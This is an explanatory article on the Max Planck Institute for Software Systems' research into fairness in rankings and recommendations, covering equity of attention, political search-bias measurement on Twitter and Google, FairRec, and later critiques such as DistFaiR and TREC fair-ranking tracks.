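# Fairness in rankings, search and two-sided recommendation: the work of the Max Planck Institute for Software Systems

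## Why the order of a list can be unfair, and who studied it

Fairness in ranking is a field of computer science that studies how ordered lists affect the people who depend on them. Search engines, job sites, rental platforms and music services use software to order the lists they show users. The order is a convenience for users, but it can determine how much a host, driver or musician on the list earns. In searches about an election, it can also affect what voters learn. From 2017 on, Krishna Gummadi's group at the Max Planck Institute for Software Systems (MPI-SWS) in Germany worked on several versions of this problem with partners in Germany, India and the United States. They developed a rule for distributing attention among the people on a list, a way to measure political bias in search results, and a recommendation algorithm meant to be fair to both sellers and buyers.

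If two flats in the same district have average guest ratings of 98 and 96 out of 100, a rental site that sorts by rating will show the first above the second to every visitor for as long as the ratings hold. The two-point difference may be little more than luck in who happened to stay there. The difference in bookings can be much larger, because most visitors look only at the top of the list. This can happen even though nobody has discriminated against the second host and the site has sorted correctly. *Equity of Attention* (Biega, Gummadi and Weikum, 2018) starts from cases like this one, where the scores are almost the same but the ranking gives people very different amounts of attention.

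### Relevance, position bias and attention

The host of each flat is a *ranked subject*, a person, listing or product that appears in a ranking and gains from being seen. Subjects are ordered by *relevance*, the system's score for how well a subject suits a query or a customer. For the flats, this score is the guests' rating, while other systems predict the score. *FairRec* (Patro, Biswas and colleagues, 2020) defines relevance as the likelihood that a particular customer would like a particular product, and estimates it from past ratings or from how often a listener has played an artist's songs.

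Both studies also use this relevance score as a measure of merit. Biega and colleagues state that they treat relevance as a proxy for worthiness and assume that the system's score is proportional to the true one. That is a large assumption, and they note that ratings on rental sites bunch towards the high end of the scale, so a small gap in points may mean a lot or nothing. Any rule that allocates attention by relevance will also reproduce any flaws in the scores.

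*Position bias* is the tendency of people to look mostly at the top of a list, whatever is there. Biega and colleagues cite 2007 work by Thorsten Joachims and Filip Radlinski as evidence that people don't click the first result simply because it is the best. The top places still drew more clicks when the experimenters shuffled the results at random. In *Quantifying Search Bias* (2017), Kulshrestha, Zafar and colleagues cite earlier research finding that searchers also trust a result more when it ranks higher, and they give this as a reason to count the top results more heavily than the rest.

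*Attention* is the share of viewers' notice that a ranked subject gets from its position. A platform could estimate it from its own records of clicks. Biega and colleagues used a simple model instead, in which the weight of position *j* is

$$w_j = p\,(1-p)^{\,j-1} \quad \text{for } j \le k, \qquad w_j = 0 \quad \text{for } j > k.$$

Here *p* is the chance that a viewer working down the list clicks on any given subject, and *k* is the last position that anyone looks at. With *p* = 0.5, *k* = 5 and the weights scaled to add up to one, the five positions get about 52, 26, 13, 6 and 3 per cent of the attention. If five flats rated within a point or two of each other fill those positions, each has about a fifth of the total relevance, yet the top flat gets sixteen times the attention of the bottom one. The extreme case is a service such as Uber, which by default shows a rider only one match,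 so the first position gets all the attention.

Patro and colleagues made the opposite simplifying assumption, that a customer looks equally at every product in a short list of recommendations, so a product's place in the list makes no difference. They define a product's *exposure* as the number of customers to whom the platform recommends it. The two models describe different kinds of screen, so a result that holds under one may not hold under the other.

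### Individuals and groups

Most earlier research on fair rankings studied *group fairness*, which means judging a system by how it treats one group compared with another, such as women and men. One common test, statistical parity, requires that outcomes not depend on a person's group. *Individual fairness* compares individual people instead. Biega and colleagues take it from a 2012 paper by Cynthia Dwork and others, who asked that a system treat people similarly if they are similarly suited to the task at hand.

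A list can pass the group test and still give equally good individuals very unequal attention. Suppose four equally good hosts, two women and two men, share a list whose positions get 40, 30, 20 and 10 per cent of the attention. If one woman is first, the men are second and third, and the other woman is last, the women together get half the attention and so do the men. But the first woman gets four times as much as the last, and she keeps that advantage if the order never changes.

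Biega and colleagues point out that fairness to individuals does imply fairness to groups. If every individual gets attention in proportion to relevance, so does every group, because a group's total is the sum over its members. But if guests rate women lower out of prejudice, attention in proportion to those ratings is also too low, both for each woman and for women as a whole. Many group tests exist to detect this problem.

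By one definition, the rental site has been fair to individuals all along. Under what researchers call meritocratic fairness, a less qualified candidate should almost never be ranked ahead of a more qualified one, and any list sorted by relevance satisfies this. But the rule doesn't limit how much more the higher-ranked candidate may receive, which is the second host's entire complaint.

### What a change of order costs the searcher

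An obvious remedy is to let the two flats take turns at the top. But each time the lower-rated flat goes first, the searcher sees a slightly worse match before a better one, and with less similar flats the loss could be serious. Anyone who reorders a list for fairness therefore needs to measure this loss. Biega and colleagues used a standard measure from search-engine research, *normalized discounted cumulative gain* (NDCG), which runs from 0 to 1 and gives more weight to relevance near the top.

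The calculation starts with the discounted cumulative gain (DCG) of the first *k* places. For each place *i*, take the relevance *r*(*i*) of whatever stands there, turn it into a gain of 2 to the power *r*(*i*) minus 1, and divide by a discount that grows slowly down the list. Then add up the results, and divide the total by the total for the ideal order:

$$\mathrm{DCG@}k = \sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{2^{\,r(i)} - 1}{\log_2(i+1)}, \qquad \mathrm{NDCG@}k = \frac{\mathrm{DCG@}k \text{ of the list shown}}{\mathrm{DCG@}k \text{ of the ideal order}}$$

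The discount is 1 for the first place, about 1.58 for the second and 2 for the third, so a flat in third place counts half as much as it would at the top. For the two flats, with relevance 0.98 and 0.96, the original order has a DCG of about 1.569 and the swapped order about 1.559. The NDCG of the swap is 0.994, a loss of less than one per cent. If the second flat's relevance were only 0.49, the same swap would lower NDCG to 0.83. A platform that required an NDCG of at least 0.9 would allow the first swap but not the second.

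Researchers usually take NDCG's ideal order from human judges, but Biega and colleagues take it from the system itself, so the original list scores 1 by definition. Their version measures how far a new list departs from the original and would not reveal that the original was poor. NDCG also discounts lower places more gently than the attention model does. Fifth place counts for 39 per cent of first place in NDCG, but only about 6 per cent in the attention model with *p* = 0.5. The searcher's loss and the host's loss are therefore based on different assumptions about how people read the same list. It is hard to see how both could be right, although NDCG is a convention for scoring lists and perhaps nobody should read it as a description of behaviour.

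### Three complaints about a list

The second host complains that a ranked subject gets too little attention for its relevance. Biega and colleagues studied this problem because people on many platforms must be seen before they can earn money. If a ride-hailing service keeps sending passengers to the same drivers, the others may not earn enough to live on, and a musician far down a list may never earn royalties. The researchers propose that attention should be proportional to relevance, across a series of rankings if this is impossible in a single one.

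A searcher can also complain that the results are politically tilted. Someone who looks up a candidate before an election cannot tell which results were ranked too low to be seen. In 2015, Robert Epstein and Ronald Robertson reported experiments in which they shifted the voting preferences of undecided people by 20 per cent or more by manipulating the order of search results. Kulshrestha and colleagues responded by studying searches on Twitter. A tilted list does not prove that the ranking system is tilted, because the posts that match the query may lean the same way before they are ranked. The researchers therefore set out to measure the two sources separately.

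The remaining complaint concerns platforms that connect *producers*, who offer products such as restaurants, songs or goods, with *customers*, who receive recommendations. A platform that gives each customer the best possible suggestions may leave many producers with hardly any exposure. Some of those producers will leave, and then customers have less to choose from. If the platform instead promotes the producers people have seen least, customers get suggestions they do not want, and some lose far more than others. Patro and colleagues wanted to guarantee both a minimum exposure for producers and a limit on how far any customer could prefer another customer's recommendations to their own.

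A platform can resolve one of these complaints without resolving another. Suppose a political search gives every author attention in exact proportion to relevance. If most of the relevant posts favour one party, most of what the searcher reads will too, so the searcher still has a complaint even though the authors don't. Rotating the listings on a rental site helps the hosts but serves the guests somewhat less well, so addressing the first complaint begins to create the third.

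| Study | Year and venue | Who is protected | What is shared out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kulshrestha and colleagues | 2017, CSCW (a conference on cooperative work and social computing); longer journal version 2018–19 | The searcher | Prominence between political sides |
| Biega and colleagues | 2018, SIGIR (a conference on information retrieval) | Each ranked subject | Searchers' attention |
| Patro and colleagues | 2020, The Web Conference | Each producer and each customer | Exposure for producers; relevant recommendations for customers |

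The entry for the search study fits the last column a little loosely, because the study measured bias but did not specify how prominent each side should be.

### The people and the money

Gummadi is the only author common to all three studies. He joined the MPI-SWS faculty in 2005 and became a director in June 2019, as the Saarland Informatics Campus announced at the time. MPI-SWS's *News 2026* (2026) still lists him as director and head of the Networked Systems group. Asia Biega and Gerhard Weikum wrote *Equity of Attention* with him from the Max Planck Institute for Informatics, a separate institute in the same city, Saarbrücken, so the work is not MPI-SWS's alone.

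Juhi Kulshrestha, Muhammad Bilal Zafar, Johnnatan Messias and Gummadi of MPI-SWS wrote the search study with Motahhare Eslami and Karrie Karahalios of the University of Illinois at Urbana-Champaign and Saptarshi Ghosh of the Indian Institute of Engineering Science and Technology in Shibpur. Karahalios also belonged to Adobe Research. The same seven people wrote the longer version, *Search bias quantification* (Kulshrestha, Eslami and colleagues, 2018), which adds a comparison with Google. It came out online in August 2018 and in the 2019 volume of the *Information Retrieval Journal*. By then Ghosh had moved to the Indian Institute of Technology (IIT) Kharagpur.

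FairRec had three authors in India and two in Germany. Gourab Patro and Niloy Ganguly were at IIT Kharagpur and Arpita Biswas was at the Indian Institute of Science, while Gummadi and Abhijnan Chakraborty were at MPI-SWS. Chakraborty had written his doctorate at Kharagpur, supervised jointly by Ganguly and Gummadi.

Most of the main authors have since moved on. Biega is now at the Max Planck Institute for Security and Privacy and Zafar at Ruhr University Bochum, according to CASA, a cybersecurity research cluster in Bochum to which both belong. Weikum has officially retired. Kulshrestha is an assistant professor at Aalto University in Finland. Chakraborty has returned to IIT Kharagpur, where he heads a Max Planck partner group on responsible AI and Ganguly heads the computer science department. Biswas joined Rutgers University in September 2024, and Patro leads the responsible-AI team at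 Quantiphi, a company in Bengaluru.

A European Research Council grant called "Foundations for Fair Social Computing" partly funded FairRec. CORDIS, the European Union's database of the research it funds, lists the grant as €2,487,500 and the host as the Max Planck Society. *Equity of Attention* drew on another of the council's grants, imPACT. The proposal for the fair-computing project named ten principles of fairness, which covered the outcomes of a computation, the process behind them and how openly a system explains both. The project's final report on CORDIS, *Periodic Reporting for period 4*, which covers the period to June 2023, defines a fair computation as one that its participants perceive as just. FairRec and the two earlier studies each use a narrower definition, a formula that a computer can check against a list without asking anyone on it.

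## Attention in proportion to relevance

A flat that is twice as relevant as another should get twice the attention. Biega and colleagues call this rule *equity of attention*. If $a_i$ is the share of attention that subject *i* gets from a ranking and $r_i$ is its relevance, then for every pair of subjects the rule requires

$$\frac{a_1}{r_1} = \frac{a_2}{r_2}.$$

Hardly any single ranking gives subjects attention in proportion to their relevance, because relevance comes from the data and the query while attention depends heavily on position. Under the attention model with *p* = 0.5 and *k* = 5, relevance would have to halve at each step down the top five and be zero for everyone below. Two equally relevant subjects in the top five would receive unequal attention in either order.

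Biega and colleagues therefore apply the rule to totals. Over a sequence of *m* rankings, *equity of amortized attention* requires

$$\frac{\sum_{l=1}^{m} a_1^l}{\sum_{l=1}^{m} r_1^l} = \frac{\sum_{l=1}^{m} a_2^l}{\sum_{l=1}^{m} r_2^l}$$

for every pair, where *l* numbers the rankings. A site can then make up for a low place today with a high place tomorrow. If all subjects have the same relevance, the rule becomes *equality of attention*. The researchers suggest this version for platforms that suspect their scores of bias and cannot correct them, and for lists that answer no query, such as the candidates on an election information page.

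To measure departures from the rule, they scale attention and relevance so that each adds up to one in every ranking. The rule then holds exactly when each subject's total attention $A_i$ equals its total relevance $R_i$, and the unfairness of a sequence is the sum of the gaps:

$$\text{unfairness} = \sum_{i} |A_i - R_i|.$$

Suppose two subjects have relevance 0.51 and 0.49 on a site where the top place gets all the attention. After two rankings in the same order, the first subject has received 2 units of attention and deserved 1.02, while the second has received 0 and deserved 0.98. Unfairness is 0.98 + 0.98 = 1.96. If the site swaps them in the second ranking, each receives 1 unit and unfairness is 0.04. Over 100 rankings, unfairness would be zero if the first subject were on top 51 times and the second 49 times, and 98 if the order never changed.

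The idea comes from theories of distributive justice, in which equity means that people's rewards are proportional to their contributions. Biega and colleagues present its extension to rankings as a normative claim, which treats searchers' attention as a resource to share out and relevance as a measure of merit. It also assumes late attention is as good as early attention, since attention is added up regardless of when it is received.

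### Reordering one list at a time

A platform cannot plan the whole sequence because it does not know what people will search for next. The method of Biega and colleagues tracks the running totals of each subject's attention and relevance, and reorders each new list to minimize the total gap between the two. The researchers write this as an *integer linear program*, a problem whose unknowns are whole numbers and whose goal and constraints are weighted sums of them.

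The unknowns are the variables $X_{i,j}$, one for every pairing of a subject *i* with a position *j*. Each is 1 if the subject goes in that position and 0 otherwise. Each subject must take exactly one position, and each position exactly one subject. With $A_i$ and $R_i$ now standing for the totals before the new ranking, the program minimizes

$$\sum_{i}\sum_{j} \left|A_i + w_j - (R_i + r_i)\right| X_{i,j}.$$

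Absolute values usually make such a problem non-linear, but this one stays linear because every quantity between the bars is known in advance: the old totals, the new relevance scores and the attention weight $w_j$ of each position. Each absolute value is therefore a fixed number for putting one subject in one place, and the solver only has to find the assignment with the smallest sum. In the example, after the first ranking, the first subject adds 0.98 in the top place and 0.02 in the second. For the other subject, these values are reversed. The swap gives a total of 0.04 and the old order 1.96, so the swap is the solution.

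To protect the searcher, a further constraint requires the new list's NDCG, measured against the original order, to be at least a threshold *θ*. Setting *θ* = 0 allows any order, while *θ* = 1 lets only subjects with equal scores change places. Swapping the two subjects gives an NDCG@1 of $(2^{0.49}-1)/(2^{0.51}-1)$, or about 0.95. A threshold of 0.96 would therefore forbid the swap at every search, however much attention the second subject was owed.

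With *n* subjects there are *n*² variables, too many for a large platform to handle at every search. Biega and colleagues therefore reordered only 100 candidates at a time: the *k* most relevant, to make sure that some permitted order existed, and the subjects owed the most attention. When none of the subjects owed the most is relevant enough to go to the top under the threshold, the program falls back on relevance order, and unfairness grows steadily until a more relevant subject is owed enough to enter the candidate set. Low-rated subjects who may never receive the attention they are owed can thus take places in the set from others whom the site could still help.

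### Trials without searchers

The researchers first tested the method on artificial lists of 100 subjects. When all the scores were equal and the top place got all the attention, each subject took one turn at the top in every 100 rankings, after which unfairness returned to zero. A fixed order would have added 1.98 to unfairness with each ranking. When scores fell linearly, any threshold above zero left more unfairness than free reordering, though thresholds below 0.8 still left less than ranking by relevance.

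When scores fell exponentially, a threshold of 0.5 or more allowed no improvement. If each score is half the one above it, for example, putting the runner-up first gives an NDCG@1 of about 0.46, which is below the threshold. But this result depends on the top place getting all the attention. When attention was spread geometrically over five places, it fell about as fast as relevance did, and the method worked very well at any threshold below 1.

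For a more realistic test, Biega and colleagues used Airbnb listings from Boston (3,944), Geneva (1,728) and Hong Kong (4,529), with guests' ratings as the measure of relevance. They repeated each city's list 20,000 times. When listings were ordered purely by relevance, unfairness grew linearly. With no quality limit and all attention on the top place, unfairness returned close to zero about every *n* rankings, where *n* is the number of listings. At first, every version of the method could reduce unfairness without any loss of quality by rotating the listings tied for the best rating.

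The researchers also cycled through seven different lists for each city, based on ratings for qualities such as cleanliness and location, for a total of 21,000 rankings. Unfairness was lower here because a listing that did badly on one list could do better on another, and because there were more ties at the top. Even *θ* = 1 worked very well. The researchers also ranked people who had answered questions on the StackExchange group of question-and-answer sites, using about 20,000 queries. The pattern was similar, but each person appeared in few rankings, so making up for lost attention took longer.

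These trials show that the program can bring attention into proportion with relevance over time, often with little loss in NDCG. They involved no searchers and calculated attention from assumed weights, so they cannot show whether any host would get more bookings. The cycles are also long, and a Boston host might wait through almost 4,000 identical searches for one turn at the top.

### Problems with the running account

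The Airbnb data show a difficulty with proportional attention, because the split depends on where the rating scale starts. Flats rated 98 and 96 should split the attention 50.5 to 49.5. If the site counts only points above 90, their scores become 8 and 6, and the split becomes 57 to 43. On the original scale, a flat rated 49 deserves half as much attention as one rated 98, although few guests may want it. Biega and colleagues scaled the ratings linearly and noted that a platform with better information could use another conversion. A platform could hardly apply the rule without first choosing a conversion.

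Exact equity for individuals implies equity for groups, but approximate equity for individuals can leave a large gap between groups. If 100 women are each owed half a unit of attention and 100 men have each received half a unit too much, no individual gap is large, but the women as a group are owed 50 units. If the surpluses and shortfalls were spread evenly across both groups, the groups would be treated equally, but the unfairness score would still be 100. Biega and colleagues acknowledge that their score, a sum over individuals, does not depend on how unfairness is distributed among them.

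*Fair ranking* (Patro, Porcaro and colleagues, 2022) reviewed the effects of biased relevance scores and other weaknesses of the field. Two of its six authors, Patro of the FairRec study and Meike Zehlike, had already published on fairness in two-sided markets with Gummadi. An appendix describes four equally good workers whom a biased model scores at 0.92, 0.91, 0.90 and 0.89. The two with the highest scores belong to the same group. Ranking the workers by score gives the top pair four times the attention of the bottom pair. Equity of attention would narrow the split to about 50.6 against 49.4 per cent, which keeps the bias in the scores but removes the much larger effect of position.

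More broadly, the review criticises researchers for usually judging fairness in one ranking or simply adding up exposure over several. In one of its examples, two news agencies publish equally good articles on the same event. The first position gets 0.6 of the attention and the second 0.4, and the agencies swap places in the next ranking, so each ends with a total of 1. But if readers' interest has halved by then, the agency that went first receives 0.8 and the other 0.7. Early clicks can also raise a subject's later relevance scores. Comparing attention with relevance would then understate the harm the delay did to the other subject, because the relevance scores would already reflect the delay.

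Attention may also fail to bring any benefit. The appendix gives an example in which two employers see different lists of three workers, arranged so that the red and blue groups each get a total exposure of 1. The second employer ignores the blue worker at the top and treats the two red workers below as first and second. The red group's effective exposure rises to 1.5 and the blue group's falls to 0.4, although each group's official exposure is still 1.

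Sellers may also respond strategically. If two sellers have two items each and all four are equally relevant, each seller gets half of the exposure. A seller who then lists a disguised copy of one item has three of the five listings and gets 60 per cent. Biega and colleagues suggest that a platform could track exposure and relevance by brand instead of by listing, but this would not solve the problem, because they add up the relevance of all a brand's listings, including the copy. They note that this version would give larger organizations more exposure, and they leave it to policymakers to decide whether that is fair.

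Patro and colleagues recommend simulations of long-term effects and better data from platforms. Some of their objections apply less to individual equity than to group methods. For instance, a platform can track the attention each person receives without knowing or guessing anyone's race or gender. The objection about timing is harder to answer, because the method relies on making up for missed attention later.

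### Did Singh and Joachims seek equality?

In *Fairness of Exposure in Rankings*, Singh and Joachims (2018) approached the same problem at the same time by randomizing the order. Their method chooses the probability that each item appears in each position, to give searchers the best expected results under a fairness constraint. It then breaks these probabilities into a mixture of ordinary rankings and draws one for each search. The platform doesn't need to keep a running account, but the method achieves fairness only on average over many draws.

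Biega and colleagues wrote that this work dealt with groups instead of individuals and with "notions of equality rather than equity". They were right about groups, since Singh and Joachims doubted that a ranking could be fair to individuals unless it was completely random. But the claim about equality was wrong. In the February 2018 version of Singh and Joachims's paper, which Biega and colleagues cite, the constraints include one that gives groups equal average exposure and another that makes a group's exposure proportional to its average relevance. *Fairness in Ranking*, a survey by Zehlike, Yang and Stoyanovich (2021), also describes the proportional constraint as equity of exposure across groups.

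The two constraints can lead to very different lists. Singh and Joachims give the example of three male job applicants with relevance around 0.8 and three female applicants with only slightly lower relevance. Ranking by relevance gives the men about 1.8 times the women's exposure. Equal exposure makes the ranking only slightly less useful to the employer here, with DCG falling from 3.819 to 3.803. If the women's relevance were close to zero, however, equal exposure would still produce the same mixture of rankings, with an irrelevant applicant in roughly every second place, whereas proportional exposure would not require this.

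Proportionality can also be impossible, even on average. If the first position gets 60 per cent of the attention and the second gets 40, a subject with 90 per cent of the relevance can get at most 60 per cent of the attention, however the orders are mixed. This limit applies to both the running account and the random draw. In a sequel, *Policy Learning for Fairness in Ranking* (2019), Singh and Joachims extended their approach to individuals and trained a ranking system to meet the constraints directly.

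### Expected exposure and the TREC trials

Biega also helped to develop an alternative. In *Evaluating Stochastic Rankings with Expected Exposure*, Diaz, Mitra and colleagues (2020) proposed that items of the same relevance grade should get the same exposure on average over repeated answers to the same query. They treated each query separately because a site that makes up for lost exposure across queries might promote an item in a search where it isn't relevant. For example, a plumber who got too little exposure in searches for plumbers might be shown to people looking for electricians.

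Under expected exposure, attention is not proportional to relevance either. An ideal system shuffles items within each relevance grade but always places higher grades above lower ones. If scores of 0.51 and 0.49 count as separate grades, the first subject always ranks first, which equity of attention was meant to prevent. If both scores fall in the same grade, the two subjects share the top place equally. Expected exposure therefore helps with near-ties only if the grades are broad enough.

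The Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), where research teams test search systems on shared data, tried out both ideas. *Overview of the TREC 2019 Fair Ranking Track* (Biega, Diaz and colleagues, 2020) describes its first fair-ranking contest, in which teams ranked academic papers over sequences of 25,000 queries. The goal was to give groups of authors exposure in proportion to relevance. Random shuffling did well on fairness but gave searchers the worst results. The order of the systems by fairness score also changed when the organizers grouped authors by citation record instead of by the wealth of their countries. The relevance scores came from clicks, which may already favour famous authors, the bias the organizers wanted to correct.

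The next year the organizers switched to expected exposure. *Overview of the TREC 2020 Fair Ranking Track* (Biega, Diaz and colleagues, 2021) reports that teams answered 200 queries 100 times each, and that the most successful systems all varied their rankings between repetitions. The 2021 contest used expected exposure again for a task about Wikipedia editors because, according to *Overview of the TREC 2021 Fair Ranking Track* (2023), a single ranking cannot spread exposure fairly enough. Through these contests, the principle of judging fairness over many rankings spread further than the 2018 formula did.

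Surveys nevertheless now routinely include the formula. *Fairness in Rankings and Recommendations* (2021) presents amortized equity of attention as the individual version of fair exposure. Because a perfect score is often unattainable, *Offline Evaluation Measures of Fairness in Recommender Systems* (2026) rescales each user's result between the fairest and unfairest possible lists. But it departs from the original idea by scoring each user's list separately before averaging, so the fairest list is always the one sorted by relevance. A site that never ranked the second flat first would therefore be perfectly fair by this measure.

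### The worst-off individual and the meaning of a query

*What's in a Query* (Balagopalan, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which Biega also co-wrote, revises the original measure in a method called DistFaiR. The method replaces the sum of the gaps with the largest individual gap, so that small gaps for many people cannot hide a large one for someone else. It also compares whole distributions of attention and relevance instead of averages alone. Someone with an even chance of being seen in each of two searches can expect one view in total, and so can someone who is certain to be seen in one search and never in the other. Only the first person's total is uncertain, and a comparison of averages misses this difference.

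For a certain class of these measures, the researchers proved that the unfairness to any group is at most the unfairness to the worst-treated individual. They define a group's attention and relevance as the averages over its members, so the theorem guarantees only that the women's average shortfall is no greater than the largest individual gap. Every woman could still be owed half a unit, as in the earlier case.

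In a trial with about 6,200 doctors from the review site RateMDs, the 2018 method reduced the largest individual gap in average attention by 28 per cent, while the matching version of DistFaiR reduced it by 70 per cent. The 2018 method also worsened two of the three measures of group unfairness, one of them by 88 per cent. On Wikipedia data from TREC 2021, the two methods reduced the largest gap equally. The 2018 method did better on the sum it was designed to minimize, so a platform has to choose between a smaller total and better protection for the worst-off. DistFaiR can also increase group unfairness, as it did on two of the three measures in one artificial dataset.

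Balagopalan and colleagues also questioned whether attention is always welcome. A doctor gains nothing from coming first in a search for the rudest doctors in town, yet the 2018 account would treat this as a benefit and give the doctor less attention elsewhere. They proposed multiplying attention by a query score that can be negative. With this change, some rankings that had looked fair turned out to be less fair, especially for groups.

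Language models produced the relevance scores for the RateMDs doctors, and they increasingly do the ranking themselves. *The Scales of Justitia* (2025), a survey of safety tests for these models, describes research on their fairness in ranking as lacking. In one study it covers, language models and other neural rankers favoured queries associated with women and Europeans. *Towards FairRAG* (2026) reports tests on the documents that a system retrieves for a language model to use in its answers. Giving equally relevant documents equal exposure did not correct the imbalance between groups, because the relevance scores were already biased. Methods that deliberately gave the disadvantaged group more exposure came closer to parity but tended to promote less relevant documents.

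## Political bias in search results

Kulshrestha and colleagues measured the political leaning of the matching posts before and after ranking, to distinguish bias introduced by the ranking from bias already present in the posts.

Every item *i* that matches a query *q* has a score $s_i$ between −1 and +1. In their study of American politics, +1 is Democratic and −1 is Republican. *Input bias* is the plain average over all *n* matching items:

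$$IB(q) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i$$

This is the leaning a searcher could expect from matching items picked at random. For the results page, the researchers start with the average leaning of the top *r* items, which they call the bias till rank *r*:

$$B(q,r) = \frac{1}{r}\sum_{i=1}^{r} s_i$$

*Output bias* is the average of these averages, taken at every rank down to *r*. *Ranking bias* is what remains after subtracting the input bias:

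$$OB(q,r) = \frac{1}{r}\sum_{i=1}^{r} B(q,i), \qquad RB(q,r) = OB(q,r) - IB(q)$$

The top item is included in every average and the bottom item in only one, so higher-ranked items count for more. In a list of five, the weights from top to bottom are about 46, 26, 16, 9 and 4 per cent.

Suppose five posts match a query, and the engine shows all of them in an order with leanings +1, +1, 0, −1, −1. The input bias is 0. The biases till ranks one to five are 1, 1, 0.67, 0.25 and 0. Output bias is their average, about 0.58, and ranking bias is the same because the input bias is 0. Reversing the list changes both to −0.58, so the order alone produces the bias. If the engine shuffled the posts at random for each search, output bias would on average equal input bias, for any set of posts. A ranking bias of zero therefore means that the results have the same bias as the matching posts, even if that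 bias is large.

### Scoring a tweet by its author

Tweets had at most 140 characters at the time, and the researchers doubted that software could judge the leaning of such a short text. Instead, they assigned each tweet its author's leaning, which they inferred from the accounts the author followed.

They began with Twitter Lists, in which users file other people's accounts under labels. The lists yielded 865 accounts that others had labelled as Democrats and 1,348 labelled as Republicans, among them politicians, party organizations and ordinary users. For any user *u*, the software then counted the topics attached to the accounts that *u* followed, such as three for politics and four for music. It turned the counts into an *interest vector* $I_u$, a list of numbers with one entry per topic, in which topics that nearly everyone follows count for less. Combining the vectors of each seed set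 gave a typical Democratic vector $I_D$ and a typical Republican vector $I_R$. The user's score is

$$\text{Bias}(u) = \cos(I_u, I_D) - \cos(I_u, I_R),$$

where the cosine measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction. The researchers rescaled the scores to run from −1 to +1 and treated anyone between −0.03 and +0.03 as neutral. Because the vectors include sport, technology and entertainment, the method can score people who follow no politicians. It can also mistake a Democrat with typically Republican hobbies for a Republican.

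The method identified the correct party for about 92 per cent of US senators, averaged over the two parties, and about 86 per cent of ordinary users who stated their politics in their profiles. Both groups had clear allegiances. The researchers also asked crowd workers to rate 200 users who had retweeted one of the parties. The method agreed with the workers on more than 80 per cent of the strong partisans, but it classified only 45 per cent of the users in the middle as neutral.

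A tweet's leaning may also differ from its author's. As a check, crowd workers labelled 881 tweets without seeing who had written them. Authors scored as Republican had written 75 per cent of the strongly Republican tweets, and authors scored as Democratic had written 80 per cent of the strongly Democratic ones. The match almost disappeared for weakly partisan tweets. Democratic authors had written 56 per cent of the weakly Republican tweets and Republican authors only 22 per cent. Democratic authors had also written 71 per cent of the tweets that the workers judged entirely neutral, so the method would count those as Democratic.

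The scores therefore probably make both the pool and the results look more Democratic than the posts in them were. Subtracting input bias from output bias removes this error only if neutral posts by partisan authors are as common on the results page as in the pool. But text classification, the alternative available at the time, was worse. Kulshrestha and colleagues tried two standard classifiers on the tweets, and each identified only about a quarter of the Democratic ones.

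### Twitter in a week of debates

The researchers applied the measures to Twitter searches from 14 to 21 December 2015, a week that included a Republican and a Democratic presidential debate. They used 25 queries: the names of 17 candidates and eight phrases or hashtags for the debates. Without logging in, they saved the top 20 results for each query every ten minutes, collecting 28,800 snapshots. For the pool, they gathered more than 8.2 million tweets containing the same terms.

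| Query | Input bias | Output bias | Ranking bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democratic candidates (average of 3) | 0.38 | 0.52 | 0.14 |
| Republican candidates (average of 14) | 0.07 | −0.11 | −0.18 |
| Hillary Clinton | 0.03 | 0.21 | 0.18 |
| Donald Trump | 0.19 | 0.29 | 0.10 |
| Lindsey Graham | 0.07 | −0.45 | −0.52 |
| "republican debate" | 0.27 | 0.53 | 0.26 |
| "rep debate" | 0.40 | 0.31 | −0.09 |

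Twitter as a whole leaned Democratic, with an average score of 0.30 for a random sample of tweets, and so did the pool of tweets for most queries. On average, the ranking shifted the results for each party's candidates towards that party. For Republican candidates, this turned a slightly Democratic pool into slightly Republican results.

Clinton and Trump, who led their parties in the polls, attracted more posts from opponents than most of their rivals did. The ranking shifted both candidates' results toward the Democrats, bringing Clinton's closer to her own party and moving Trump's further from his. This matters to a candidate if opponents' posts are hostile, and the researchers report that every such post they sampled from the two candidates' results criticized or ridiculed the candidate.

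The wording of a query also affected the political bias of its results. The results for "republican debate" leaned much more Democratic than those for "rep debate", although its pool leaned less Democratic. In other cases the difference was already in the pool. The hashtag #demdebate had an input bias of 0.56 and an output bias of 0.57, while #democraticdebate had an input bias of 0.19 and an output bias of 0.28. The two hashtags evidently had different groups of users, and somebody who clicked on one of them had no way of knowing this.

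To find out what drove the ranking, the researchers reordered the results by retweets and then by favourites. For Graham, this produced ranking biases of −0.45 and −0.56, close to Twitter's own −0.52, and the biases were similarly close for most other queries. They concluded that popularity explains much of the ranking bias. Democratic-leaning users wrote more of the posts about Graham, but the popular posts about him came mostly from Republicans.

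The test is weaker than it looks because it reordered only tweets that Twitter had already chosen for its top results. If nearly all of those tweets came from Republicans, almost any order would give a Republican-leaning score. A random order of the same tweets would have shown how much popularity added to the score, but the researchers did not report one.

### Google compared with Twitter news

Outsiders cannot collect every web page that matches a Google search, so Kulshrestha and colleagues could measure only output bias for Google. They compared Google's top 20 results with those from Twitter's "news" filter over the same week, using the 21 queries that were not hashtags. This time they scored news outlets using ratings from earlier research. They counted Wikipedia as neutral and a candidate's own pages as leaning towards the candidate's party.

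Google's results for a candidate usually leaned toward that candidate's party. On a scale where positive scores lean Democratic, the average was 0.63 for Democratic candidates and −0.26 for Republicans, compared with 0.47 and 0.08 on Twitter news. For Trump, the score was −0.52 on Google and 0.54 on Twitter news. Google's results also varied far less over time, with an average standard deviation of 0.05, compared with 0.45 for Twitter news.

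One reason is that candidates' own websites and social media profiles supplied 24 per cent of Google's results for them, but only 7 per cent of Twitter's news results. People who search for a politician's name may well want the official site, so some of this "bias" is useful to them. The researchers also worried that relying on candidates' own pages makes it easier for candidates to manipulate Google's results.

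The comparison is rough, since they could score 86 per cent of the Google results but only 45 per cent of those from Twitter news. They then compared Twitter's news filter with its default "top" results, and concluded that the news filter highlights posts that lean much more Democratic. They misread their own scale here, calling the Republican candidates' input bias of +0.07 slightly Republican when positive scores mean a Democratic lean. The news filter in fact hardly changed the average, from 0.07 to 0.08. Even that comparison is doubtful, because they had scored the input posts by their authors' interests and the news results by outlet ratings.

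### What a score of zero can hide

A page of only partisan posts can have nearly the same output bias as a page of neutral ones. Five neutral posts have an output bias of 0, and five partisan posts in the order +1, −1, −1, −1, +1 have an output bias of −0.007.

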